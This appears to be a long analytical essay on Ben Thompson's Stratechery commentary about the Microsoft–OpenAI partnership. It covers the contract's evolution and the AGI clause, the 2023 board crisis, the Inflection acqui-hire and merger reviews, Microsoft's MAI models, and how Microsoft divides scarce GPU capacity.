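# Stratechery on Microsoft and OpenAI: Ben Thompson's analysis of the partnership and of Microsoft's AI strategy

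## Who Ben Thompson is, and what Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

Ben Thompson has written Stratechery, a newsletter and website about the business strategy of technology companies, since 2013, and full-time since 2014. Since early 2023 he has written repeatedly about the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied computing power through Azure, its cloud business, and built OpenAI's models into its own products. Thompson has covered the partnership as it grew and then loosened, and has interviewed executives at both companies. He often returns to three disputed questions: whether Microsoft was right to depend on a company it did not control, how it should divide scarce computing power, and whether it can swap one AI model for another inside its products.

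### Thompson and his possible biases

Stratechery's Articles are long, free essays published about once a week. Its Updates come out three times a week for paying subscribers, whose fees make up the vast majority of Thompson's income. Thompson writes in *About*, his statement of background and ethics, that no company pays him for his opinions, that he owns no individual shares in companies he covers, and that he has taken no consulting or speaking work from them since 2016.

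Thompson once worked for Microsoft, on Windows. He says the job has no effect on his opinions beyond the insight it gave him. His view of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, probably matters more. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Thompson described himself in *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* as "a proponent of Satya Nadella's leadership" and admitted that his analysis of the OpenAI partnership "was lacking".

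His interviews also depend on executives agreeing to talk, sometimes on their terms. In April 2026 he held back an interview with Altman and Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, until their companies had announced a joint product. Relying on this access gives him some reason to stay on good terms with the people he covers, though he has been blunt about Microsoft's mistakes and his own.

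### Two ideas he applies to Microsoft

The first idea is the distinction between integration and modularisation. An integrated company builds adjoining parts of a product together, as Apple does when it tunes the iPhone's operating system to its own chips. A modular product combines replaceable parts. IBM built its first personal computer that way, with a chip from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and those two suppliers came to dominate the market.

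Thompson's rule of thumb is that a new product needs deep integration inside a single company, and that partnerships come later. Microsoft and OpenAI were an exception because OpenAI made the technology and Microsoft made the product. Thompson asked about this in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, in February 2023, when Microsoft had just put an OpenAI model into its search engine. Altman replied that he had once had a "fantasy" of training a model and handing it over with no further involvement. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's early input on how the model should behave, and data back from the finished product, while Microsoft needed help deploying the model for each use. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the example of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that took teams from OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The companies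 were therefore integrating their work despite being separate. Altman called the level of dependence "a little bit scary" and added that no contract could protect either side from it.

The second idea is commoditising complements. A complement is something people use alongside your product, and when it gets cheaper, demand for your product rises. Thompson takes the idea from an essay by the software writer Joel Spolsky, which he quotes in Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five*. His example is Apple's investment in WebKit, the open-source software that displays web pages in its browser. That investment makes the iPhone more valuable by helping the web work well on it.

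AI models are a complement to the cloud services and office software that Microsoft sells. Spolsky's logic implies that Microsoft should want many interchangeable models at low prices, while the logic of integration implies that it should work as closely as possible with the maker of the best one. Thompson saw Microsoft shift from integration towards interchangeable models. He wrote in a May 2024 article, which Reece (2024) quoted on his blog, that much of Microsoft's rhetoric and action since the OpenAI board crisis had gone into "abstracting models away", which means building products so that the model underneath can change.

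### The contract, 2019 to 2026

The contract's oddest term, that Microsoft could lose its rights if the research it was paying for produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), goes back to the beginning. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed capital for computing power but that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner.

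The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly set a firmer test for AGI than the charter's. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board also had sole authority to declare AGI. After such a declaration, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones.

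The main terms appear in announcements by OpenAI and Microsoft (2019), Microsoft (2023), OpenAI (2023), Microsoft (January 2025), OpenAI (October 2025) and OpenAI (2026). "API" is the interface through which other companies' software calls the models, and "IP" is intellectual property.

| | July 2019 | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money or stake** | $1 billion | "Multibillion" investment, the third round | Microsoft remains a major investor; OpenAI makes a large new Azure commitment | Stake of about 27%, worth some $135 billion; OpenAI orders a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
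| **Who may host the models** | Azure only | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI may build more, mainly for research and training | First refusal ends; API products stay on Azure, other products can run on any cloud | Any cloud; Azure is the primary one and normally gets products first |
| **Who may sell them** | Microsoft is preferred partner | OpenAI and Microsoft, independently | OpenAI directly, and Azure; no other cloud for the API | As before until AGI, except for US national security customers | OpenAI, through any cloud |
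| **Microsoft's rights to the technology** | Licence to some "pre-AGI" technology | Use of the models across its products | Use of OpenAI's IP in its products, through 2030 | Models and products through 2032, including those after AGI; research methods until AGI or 2030 | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 |
| **Revenue sharing** | No mention | No mention | Both companies pay | Continues until AGI, with payments over a longer period | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |
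| **AGI clause** | Licence covers "pre-AGI" technology | No mention | No mention | An expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI | No longer affects payments; the clause appears dead |

Microsoft did not disclose the size of its 2023 investment, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted at the time. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023) put the earlier rounds at $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. A Chinese news report on Microsoft's annual filing, 陆's *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (2026), gives a total commitment of $13 billion, of which Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026. Subtracting the earlier rounds from the total commitment gives an estimate of about $10 billion for the 2023 round.

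### What changed in April 2026

In February, two months before the April amendment, OpenAI made AWS the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the news did not change their October terms, but they rewrote those terms in April. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had arrangements with both Amazon and Google, so the new agreement seemed to give Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening.

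Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 and can go on building OpenAI's models and products into its own. The licence is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to Microsoft's competitors.

OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. The announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap, but market watchers in Mawson (2026), *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*, put the percentage at 20%. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", a phrase Willison and Foley both read as the end of the AGI clause.

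Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI products on Azure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of those payments as Microsoft's compensation for giving up exclusivity.

Thompson approved, arguing in Stratechery the next day that exclusivity had been damaging Microsoft's investment. Many large companies wanted AI models on whichever cloud they already used, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic was benefiting from that. As a major shareholder, Microsoft stood to gain if OpenAI could sell everywhere. Ten months earlier, Thompson had recommended nearly the reverse. In *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, from June 2025, he urged Microsoft to secure Azure's exclusivity permanently, "even if that means giving up many of their rights" to OpenAI's business. To explain what had changed since then, he points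 mainly to Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026.

The companies do not appear to have amended their agreement again by early December 2026, though more money now passes between them. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. In the quarter that ended on 30 September, it generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

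### A footnote that does not fit

In a footnote to his November 2023 Article, Thompson wrote that the original agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own with OpenAI's technology, and that he understood the most recent agreement had removed this restriction. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' later account. In October 2025, OpenAI listed among the changed terms that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" suggests that some restriction had lasted until then.

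Thompson was writing about AGI based on OpenAI's technology, while the October sentence covers AGI by any route. A separate October term limits the computing power used for models if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI. It seems more likely that Thompson was mistaken than that the 2023 agreement lifted one restriction and kept another. The reason is that TechRepublic, writing about the October deal, says the earlier contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI with OpenAI's research, which is the restriction he thought had been lifted.

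Thompson suggested that week that Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI for $0, since it had rights to the technology and was about to hire Altman and his colleagues. The footnote, which he attached to this suggestion, matters because if the bar still stood, Microsoft would have had the people and the code but could not have used them to pursue AGI.

### The forecast of January 2023

Thompson made his best-known prediction about the partnership in *AI and the Big Five*, published in the month of the third investment. He assessed Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft using the business scholar Clayton Christensen's distinction between sustaining and disruptive technologies. A sustaining technology improves what an established company already sells, while a disruptive one usually starts out worse than the existing product, so managers can easily dismiss it, but then improves. Thompson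 concluded that Microsoft "seems the best placed of all" and gave three reasons.

Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Serving OpenAI was "incredibly expensive", and Thompson thought OpenAI had a "sweetheart deal" on capacity. But he also thought OpenAI had the best chance of becoming the next technology giant, and if it did, it would grow on Azure and spend its money there.

Microsoft could risk its search business for a chance at a much larger share of the market, because its search engine, Bing, brought in little revenue by Microsoft's standards. Google had more to lose, since it earns money when people choose among links, some of which are advertisements, and a chatbot that answers the question leaves them less to click on. Scott accepted this reasoning in the interview a month later, saying that gaining share would be "just great for Microsoft" even if advertising paid less in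 the new format.

Office software was the easiest way for Microsoft to make money from AI, because it already sold Office by subscription and could charge extra for AI features. Thompson wrote that Microsoft would need to copy GitHub Copilot, which helped users without becoming a nuisance like Clippy, the animated paperclip in older versions of Office.

The Azure argument depended on a contract term that Microsoft gave up in stages between January 2025 and April 2026. The other two depended on whether people would use the products. Thompson acknowledged in the same Article that open-source models might turn AI into a commodity, which would leave less profit for any single company, but his case for Microsoft left out the risk of relying on OpenAI. He returned to the partnership almost immediately in a paid Update, whose public summary line calls the relationship "weird". In Stratechery's *Microsoft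 and Software Survival* (February 2026), he reprinted the forecast "somewhat sheepishly" and said that much of it now seemed "woefully shortsighted".

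## Was Microsoft right to depend on OpenAI?

Microsoft's case for the partnership starts with an admission that it had fallen behind. In an interview published with Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI* in May 2024, Scott said that people at Microsoft already recognised this in 2017. The company had put a lot of money and staff into AI but had spread them across too many projects.

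That had become a costly way to work as the technology changed. A company like Microsoft might once have had a hundred teams, each with its own data and model for a single purpose. Large language models could serve many purposes, so it made more sense to pay for one central training effort. By 2019, Scott said, Microsoft had a fairly clear idea of the scaling laws, the regularities used to predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The company had "two or three options", which he did not name, and he and Nadella judged that working with OpenAI was the fastest.

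Altman and Scott had described the origins of the deal to Stratechery in February 2023. Altman and Nadella talked for a few minutes at a conference in the summer of 2018, and Scott then took over the discussions. Altman said few companies could offer OpenAI the capital and computing power it needed. Thompson asked Scott whether Microsoft now depended completely on another company for its most important technology. Scott did not answer directly, but said it was a mistake to "peanut butter" scarce researchers, computing power and data across competing projects, and that Microsoft had stopped some of its own AI work and accelerated the rest. Altman gave Scott 75–80% of the credit for the partnership's success, so Scott was largely defending his own decision.

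In May 2024 Nadella defended the partnership by comparing OpenAI with earlier partners: Intel, whose chips ran Windows, and SAP, the business software company that Microsoft worked with while building its database. A company that makes every layer itself does well, he said, "until one layer of yours is not competitive". OpenAI had also believed in the value of computing power more strongly than anyone else, including people inside Microsoft.

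The comparison with Intel is generous, because Intel sold chips and left office software to Microsoft, while OpenAI sells ChatGPT to many of the people Microsoft wants as Copilot users. Nadella accepted that the two companies would compete, and he had already privately made a more worrying comparison from the same period.

### What Nadella feared in 2022

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had lost the PC market to its suppliers. The email became public in May 2026, when Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accuses Microsoft of helping its leaders betray the organisation's charitable purpose.

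GeekWire reported that Nadella testified that investing in OpenAI was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without one. He said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He therefore wanted Microsoft to have rights to the technology and to keep building up its own knowledge.

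This supports Scott's account of a deliberate choice between concentrating resources and spreading them. It also shows that Nadella had seen the danger nine months before Thompson published a forecast that did not mention it.

### The crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as a director. Brockman then resigned. Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that both men would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues. Thompson published *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* on Monday.

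Thompson's argument begins with the board's legal duty. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. After Musk stopped funding it in 2018, it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them limited profits, with Microsoft as a minority owner. The non-profit still controlled the company, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The directors could dismiss Altman if they thought he was endangering the mission. Thompson wrote that the board "is in fact doing its job", though technology investors were shocked to see it destroy so much value.

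OpenAI was therefore an unstable company to do business with. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into products from Windows to Dynamics, its software for managing customers and business operations. It was also building infrastructure specifically for OpenAI and had just released a chip tuned to run OpenAI's models. But the people in charge of OpenAI had no duty to protect Microsoft's work. Thompson wrote that commitment on this scale to a partner not motivated by profit "now seems absurd", and he admitted that his earlier analysis had missed the problem. He had previously disliked OpenAI's structure for nearly the opposite reason. He worried that nothing would restrain Altman, because Altman owned no shares.

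Thompson argued that the board "had no leverage" because it had no capital of its own. OpenAI needed enormous computing power and had ruled out a conventional venture capital deal, so it gave Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for Azure credits. By Thompson's account, Microsoft held a perpetual licence to everything short of AGI, including the source code and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not stop Microsoft from hiring him and his team and continuing with the same technology. OpenAI, a charity founded to develop AI safely, seemed about to hand its work and many of its staff to one of the world's largest companies.

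Thompson also gave the directors' side, endorsing a column by the journalist Eric Newcomer. Newcomer's sources said that some directors found Altman dishonest and unreliable in his dealings with them, and felt unable to oversee the company because they could not believe him. Newcomer urged readers to wait for more facts. Thompson agreed, adding that he was wary of any account of the weekend that fitted his existing opposition to AI "doomers" too neatly.

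Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* says that once a majority of the board was willing to dismiss Altman, the directors moved quickly because they expected him to fight back with enormous resources. They gave OpenAI's employees little explanation and failed to plan for their disbelief or what followed. A later investigation found no wrongdoing, according to *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and Altman rejoined the board. That finding does not fully answer Newcomer's point, because directors who cannot trust a chief executive's word have a problem even if he has done nothing improper.

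### Did Microsoft acquire OpenAI for $0?

Thompson wrote that Microsoft's apparent $0 acquisition of OpenAI came with "zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit". The acquisition depended on Altman and his colleagues actually moving to Microsoft. On his blog Daring Fireball, Gruber (2023) noted the same day that Nadella had admitted on television that Altman and Brockman had not yet signed. Nadella laughed when asked who would be running OpenAI the next day, because he did not know.

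By Wednesday Altman was back as OpenAI's chief executive, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were out. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, saw this as a good result for Microsoft. It was certainly better than a ruined partner, but Microsoft had not acquired anything. It still had the dependency that Thompson had just called absurd, without the team that had seemed to solve the problem.

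His point about leverage has held up better. The board could not uphold its decision for even a week. Microsoft's money was only part of the reason. The staff's loyalty to Altman mattered too, but Nadella's offer gave them somewhere to go. Microsoft also had some influence over what followed. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI asked for his views on new directors. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom OpenAI later appointed. He said the board could have ignored him.

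The claim about antitrust risk soon looked too confident. Less than three weeks after the essay, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for comments on whether the partnership amounted to a merger, according to CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The regulator took until March 2025 to decide, in CMA's *Merger Update* (2025), that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger law. But that review covered the partnership as it stood, while Thompson had been writing about hiring most of a company's talent while holding a licence to its technology. Microsoft did this with a different company four months after the essay.

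### The Inflection hiring

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two co-founders of the AI company Inflection. Most of Inflection's 70 employees came with them. Suleyman, who had also co-founded DeepMind, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) reported the price of the deal. The Decoder's *Microsoft's $650 million Inflection deal could be a ploy* says $620 million was for a licence to offer Inflection's models on Azure, and $30 million was for Inflection to waive its legal rights over the mass hiring. Inflection planned to pass some of the money to its investors. Robison's *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft took no shares in the company. Inflection's third founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's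 board.

The fee looked high because Microsoft's licence was not exclusive and The Decoder judged that Inflection's models could not compete with those of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Microsoft's Brazen AI Inflection* (2024) called the fee essentially a way round Washington's hostility to large technology companies buying start-ups. Thompson wrote, in the public summary of his paid Update in Stratechery's *AI & Machine Learning* archive, that Microsoft was acquiring Inflection "in everything but name", which made the deal "very strange".

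Several regulators agreed with Thompson about the substance. Microsoft argued to the CMA that no staff had been transferred, because each employee had chosen to resign and sign a new contract, and that the assets it gained were "factors of production" outside merger control. The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. It found that the deal was a merger, but cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*, an analysis by the law firm Noerr, attributes the clearance to how few people used Inflection's products.

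The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger but never ruled on it. As Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) explains, the EU's highest court held in September 2024 that member states could not refer a deal to the Commission if they lacked the power to review it themselves. All seven states that had referred the Inflection deal then withdrew their requests. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, likewise treated such a hiring as a possible merger, but found that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

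Microsoft would have taken on some antitrust risk by hiring Altman's team. Regulators didn't block its hiring of Inflection's staff, either because Inflection was small or because a regulator lacked jurisdiction. OpenAI had more than 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so hiring its team would probably have faced a much tougher review.

In *AI: Microsoft's AI Backup Plan*, Parekh read the Inflection hiring as part of a search for alternatives that Microsoft had sped up after the board crisis. Thompson saw the company's direction similarly. In the May 2024 article that Reece quoted, he wrote that the crisis had made Microsoft face how "exceptionally risky" it was to build a strategy around a partner it did not control. When he asked Scott that month how stressful the crisis had been, Scott agreed that it had been stressful but pointed out that Microsoft had built the PC business with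 partners too.

### Growing apart, 2024 to 2025

Thompson made several of his next judgements in paid Updates, and only their titles and brief summaries are public. On Stratechery's *Azure* page, he describes Microsoft's autumn 2024 earnings call as the clearest sign yet that its relationship with OpenAI was "at best misaligned, and at worst on life support".

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Altman presented it at the White House with President Trump while Nadella was in Davos. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Stargate Deal Heralds Shift Away From Microsoft* carried a press report that the announcement followed months of tension. At the same time, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's work. The summary of Thompson's Update "Stargate,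 The End of Microsoft and OpenAI" on Stratechery's *Stargate* page says that the two announcements "mark the end of the relevant portion of their partnership".

Andrew Sharp, who hosts a podcast with Thompson, wrote in Stratechery's weekly digest that Thompson thought the companies now had misaligned goals and expectations. On the podcast, they concluded that both companies were nevertheless acting rationally. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Declares Its Hardware Independence (Sort Of) With Stargate Project* offered a less final interpretation, that OpenAI at the very least wanted to persuade Microsoft to treat it better when it bought capacity on Azure. The article likened Stargate to the Amdahl coffee mug that IBM's customers would drink from when a salesman came to discuss renewal, as a hint that they could buy IBM-compatible mainframes from Amdahl instead.

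Later events fit The Next Platform's account better than Thompson's title. OpenAI ordered $250 billion of Azure services that October, which makes it hard to say that anything except exclusivity had ended. Thompson's advice in June to make exclusivity permanent suggests he still saw value in the partnership. In November 2025 he summarised Microsoft's latest results as a declaration of independence from OpenAI, with Microsoft planning to build the "scaffolding" for AI. The companies were less dependent on each other by then, but Microsoft still relied on OpenAI's models and made money from its growth.

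### "A little bit lulled to sleep"

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026), Thompson told Nadella that everyone had thought Microsoft was far ahead because of OpenAI. He asked whether Microsoft had been "a little bit lulled to sleep", handing OpenAI too much of the work, and now had to adjust.

Nadella did not say yes or no. He answered that competition had increased and that Microsoft was now up against Google and companies he would not have heard of in 2018. He said this showed that the bet had been worth making. He also called OpenAI's rise a "fantastic outcome for our shareholders" and pointed out that the two companies would remain each other's partners and customers until 2032.

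The financial part of his defence is strong. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion in a memo to the board in January 2023. By October 2025 Microsoft's stake was worth more than $92 billion on paper, though Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. Microsoft had also earned about $9.5 billion in total revenue from the relationship, according to testimony reported by Quartz (2026). OpenAI generated $10 billion for Microsoft in a single quarter later that year, so the $9.5 billion must cover an earlier period or a narrower kind of income.

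But Thompson was asking about Microsoft's own technology, which can be weak even if the investment was good. Nadella had testified only weeks earlier that Microsoft's AI teams went short of computing power so that OpenAI could have it. Nobody can know whether those teams would have produced anything comparable with more of it, but it seems unlikely that they would have by 2023, given how far behind Scott says they were. The case against Microsoft is stronger for the years after the crisis, when it knew that OpenAI was unstable. It hired Suleyman's team within months, but could not show a broad family of models to rival its suppliers' until June 2026.

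### How Microsoft trains the MAI models

Microsoft announced seven of these models at its developer conference that month. It trains them from scratch, without distillation (training one model to imitate another's answers). Nadella said he wanted models with a "clean lineage" that business customers could license and then keep training on their own data. He confirmed that this kind of deep customisation is possible only with MAI models, not OpenAI's.

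Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Nadella calls the repeated improvement "hill-climbing". He said Microsoft doesn't use distillation in this stage but does use OpenAI's technology "at the very end". Some of the gains come from a method he called RKLD, or "reverse knowledge distillation", plus more reinforcement learning. Microsoft then tests its own models against OpenAI's.

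Nadella did not explain RKLD, but the letters suggest a technique based on reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If *p* is the teacher model's probability for each possible next word and *q* is the student's, ordinary distillation typically minimises the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*). This penalises the student for giving too little probability to words that the teacher might produce. The reverse version minimises the sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*), which penalises the student for favouring words that the teacher rates as unlikely. The student can generate its own answers while the teacher scores them word by word. That is much easier for a company that holds the teacher's weights, as Microsoft does, than for a customer who sees only finished text. If Microsoft is using this method, its licence is helping it to build the replacement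 for the models it licenses.

Nadella's statement also appears to conflict with Microsoft's marketing. Suleyman stressed that the main reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was not distilled from other companies' models. Both statements could be true if Microsoft applies the OpenAI step only to versions for its own products, but Nadella did not draw that distinction and Thompson did not press him on it. Thompson instead remarked that "the clock is ticking" on Microsoft's access, and Nadella replied that five years were left.

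MAI-Thinking-1 was competitive in June, but not the leader. Stratechery's *The Nvidia AI PC, Project Solara, Microsoft AI* quotes Microsoft's claims that the model performed as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests with human judges and matched the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 on a widely used coding benchmark. Microsoft also said that an MAI model, after further training on Excel tasks, matched OpenAI's GPT 5.4 at a tenth of the cost. These were Microsoft's own comparisons, some on tasks it had specially trained its models to do, and its rivals have since released stronger models.

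Thompson found the models "pretty decent, all things considered". He was more interested in the offer to let companies keep a customised model to themselves, without sharing their data with AI labs that might compete with them. He questioned whether those customers' models would keep up with the best ones. But he thought Microsoft might not need the best performance, because it had long kept its position by helping cautious companies adopt new technology at their own pace.

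## How should Microsoft divide its scarce computing power?

Microsoft cannot rent a chip to a customer while using it to train an MAI model. In June 2026 Nadella told Stratechery that he divides computing power among three "buckets": Azure's customers, of which OpenAI is the largest; Microsoft's own applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot; and Microsoft's own research. The three compete mostly for GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Microsoft has been short of GPUs since at least 2024, so it has to choose which needs to leave unmet.

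### Scott and Nadella on spending in 2024

In May 2024, Thompson asked Scott whether it was better to have too much computing power or too little. Scott said there was "relatively little downside" to having too much, though the question was theoretical because Microsoft had no excess. He was not worried about demand, and said that if he could, he would increase capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

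Scott was confident because he did not think the most capable models were close to the point where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. He admitted that training data was already hard to find, but expected models to produce some of it themselves. For example, a model can write practice programs, and other software can check that they run. Costs were falling because the chips and the methods for using them were improving. He had just told developers that OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a twelfth as much as GPT-4 and ran six times as fast. He was also betting that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before a mathematician did, though probably with some human help.

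Nadella was more cautious. Thompson pointed out that Microsoft's capex had risen from 13% to 26% of gross profit in seven years. Nadella replied that a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centres at the largest scale, now had to spend $50 billion or $60 billion a year. But he said "you can't far outstrip your revenue growth". Training a new model requires a sudden jump in computing power, while the power needed to run finished models depends on user demand. He thought Microsoft could adjust without much trouble if demand fell.

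Scott's reasoning favours building early, because unused capacity does little harm. Nadella's favours waiting for revenue to justify the next step.

### The January 2026 results

On Microsoft's (2026) earnings call on 28 January, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, reported capital expenditure of $37.5 billion for the last three months of 2025, up 66% on a year earlier. About two-thirds of it went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. Azure's revenue grew 39%, or 38% after adjusting for exchange rates.

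Hood called that growth "slightly ahead of expectations", presumably meaning Microsoft's own forecast. Investors had hoped for more, and Microsoft's shares fell 10% the next day. According to a Bloomberg report that Stratechery quotes, the fall wiped out $357 billion of market value, the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history. Thompson wrote the following week that Azure's growth had fallen a percentage point short, though by June he was putting the miss at about 0.1%. Even a full point was worth only about $180 million in quarterly revenue, since Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026 after growing 41%, which means it had averaged about $18 billion a quarter the year before.

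Investors were worried about more than the $180 million. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told Hood on the call that capex was growing faster than investors had expected and Azure perhaps more slowly, and that this made them doubt the return on the spending.

Hood answered that investors were wrong to look for the return in Azure alone. New GPUs go first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, and Azure's customers get the remainder. She said investors should treat the Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide", because it depends on how many GPUs Microsoft leaves for customers, who would take more if they could. She said Azure's growth "would have been over 40" percent if she had given it every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters.

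Nadella defended the choice as managing a portfolio. He said that winning Microsoft 365 and GitHub customers matters, as does winning Azure customers. Microsoft weighs the profit margin on each and how much the customer will be worth over time. He added that spending on computing power is also research spending.

The call gave investors a second reason to worry. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in commercial remaining performance obligations (RPO), or about $281 billion. Commercial RPO is revenue that business customers have contracted for but Microsoft has not yet earned.

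Thompson mistakenly wrote that OpenAI made up 45% of "Azure's" RPO. Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial contracts, including those for office software. OpenAI's commitment is for Azure, so its share of Azure's own contracts must be higher than 45%, and Azure depended on it more than Thompson's wording suggests. When another analyst asked how durable the OpenAI business was, Hood focused on the other 55%, which she rounded to about $350 billion and which had grown 28% in a year.

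### Thompson's defence of the decision

Thompson thought Microsoft was right to put its own products first. It makes better margins on productivity software than on renting out Azure, and its software customers are worth more over time. The choice was also defensive, because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for office work, and a poor Copilot would have made it easier for them to win Microsoft's customers.

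Thompson considered research just as important. AI makes code cheaper to produce for every software company, so he expected them to move into one another's markets. Microsoft would have to add products to keep its position, and writing them with AI takes a lot of GPUs.

The point about margins holds for whole divisions. In the quarter Hood was reporting, the division that sells Microsoft 365 had an operating margin of 60%, against 42% for the division that includes Azure. But much of Microsoft 365's profit comes from ordinary software that needs few GPUs, and Hood said that growing Copilot use was reducing margins. Neither Hood nor Nadella compared the profit from running Copilot on one more GPU with the profit from renting it out, which is the comparison that matters here.

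Nadella did not fully accept the argument either. When Thompson suggested in June that Microsoft's real advantage lay in its higher-margin businesses, Nadella replied that infrastructure's total profit was already close to overtaking those businesses' total profit. The stronger part of Thompson's case is therefore that Microsoft needs to fend off rivals and develop new products.

### Azure as a chip foundry

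Thompson conceded that Azure's customers could fairly "feel a bit put out". A company that rents GPUs from Microsoft to build an office assistant competes with Copilot, and Microsoft decides how many GPUs that company can have.

Thompson compared Azure with chip manufacturing before the rise of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that now makes most of the world's advanced chips. A chip designer without a factory could then rent space on the production lines of Intel or Texas Instruments, but risked losing it when the owner needed the line for its own chips. TSMC introduced the "pure play" foundry, which made chips only for customers and so had none of its own to favour. At Azure, he wrote, "Microsoft has first dibs, and then OpenAI, and then everyone else". He expected Amazon and Google to make similar choices.

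Thompson concluded that he had underrated Oracle and the "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. They could become foundries for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The comparison fits neoclouds better than Oracle, which also sells a lot of business software.

It also exaggerates the danger for customers with long contracts. Hood said on the January call that Microsoft had already sold many of its GPUs for their entire useful life, including those for some of its largest customers. She was explaining who gets new chips and did not suggest that Microsoft takes back capacity that customers have paid for, so the customers at a disadvantage are those who want more.

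Thompson put their complaint to Nadella in June: "I'm competing against my supplier". Nadella said that Microsoft was protecting established companies on Azure by refusing to rent raw GPUs to many "neolabs", new AI research companies, although renting to them would have been "easy money". Microsoft therefore ranks long-standing Azure customers ahead of start-ups with cash to spend, a distinction that Thompson's "everyone else" leaves out.

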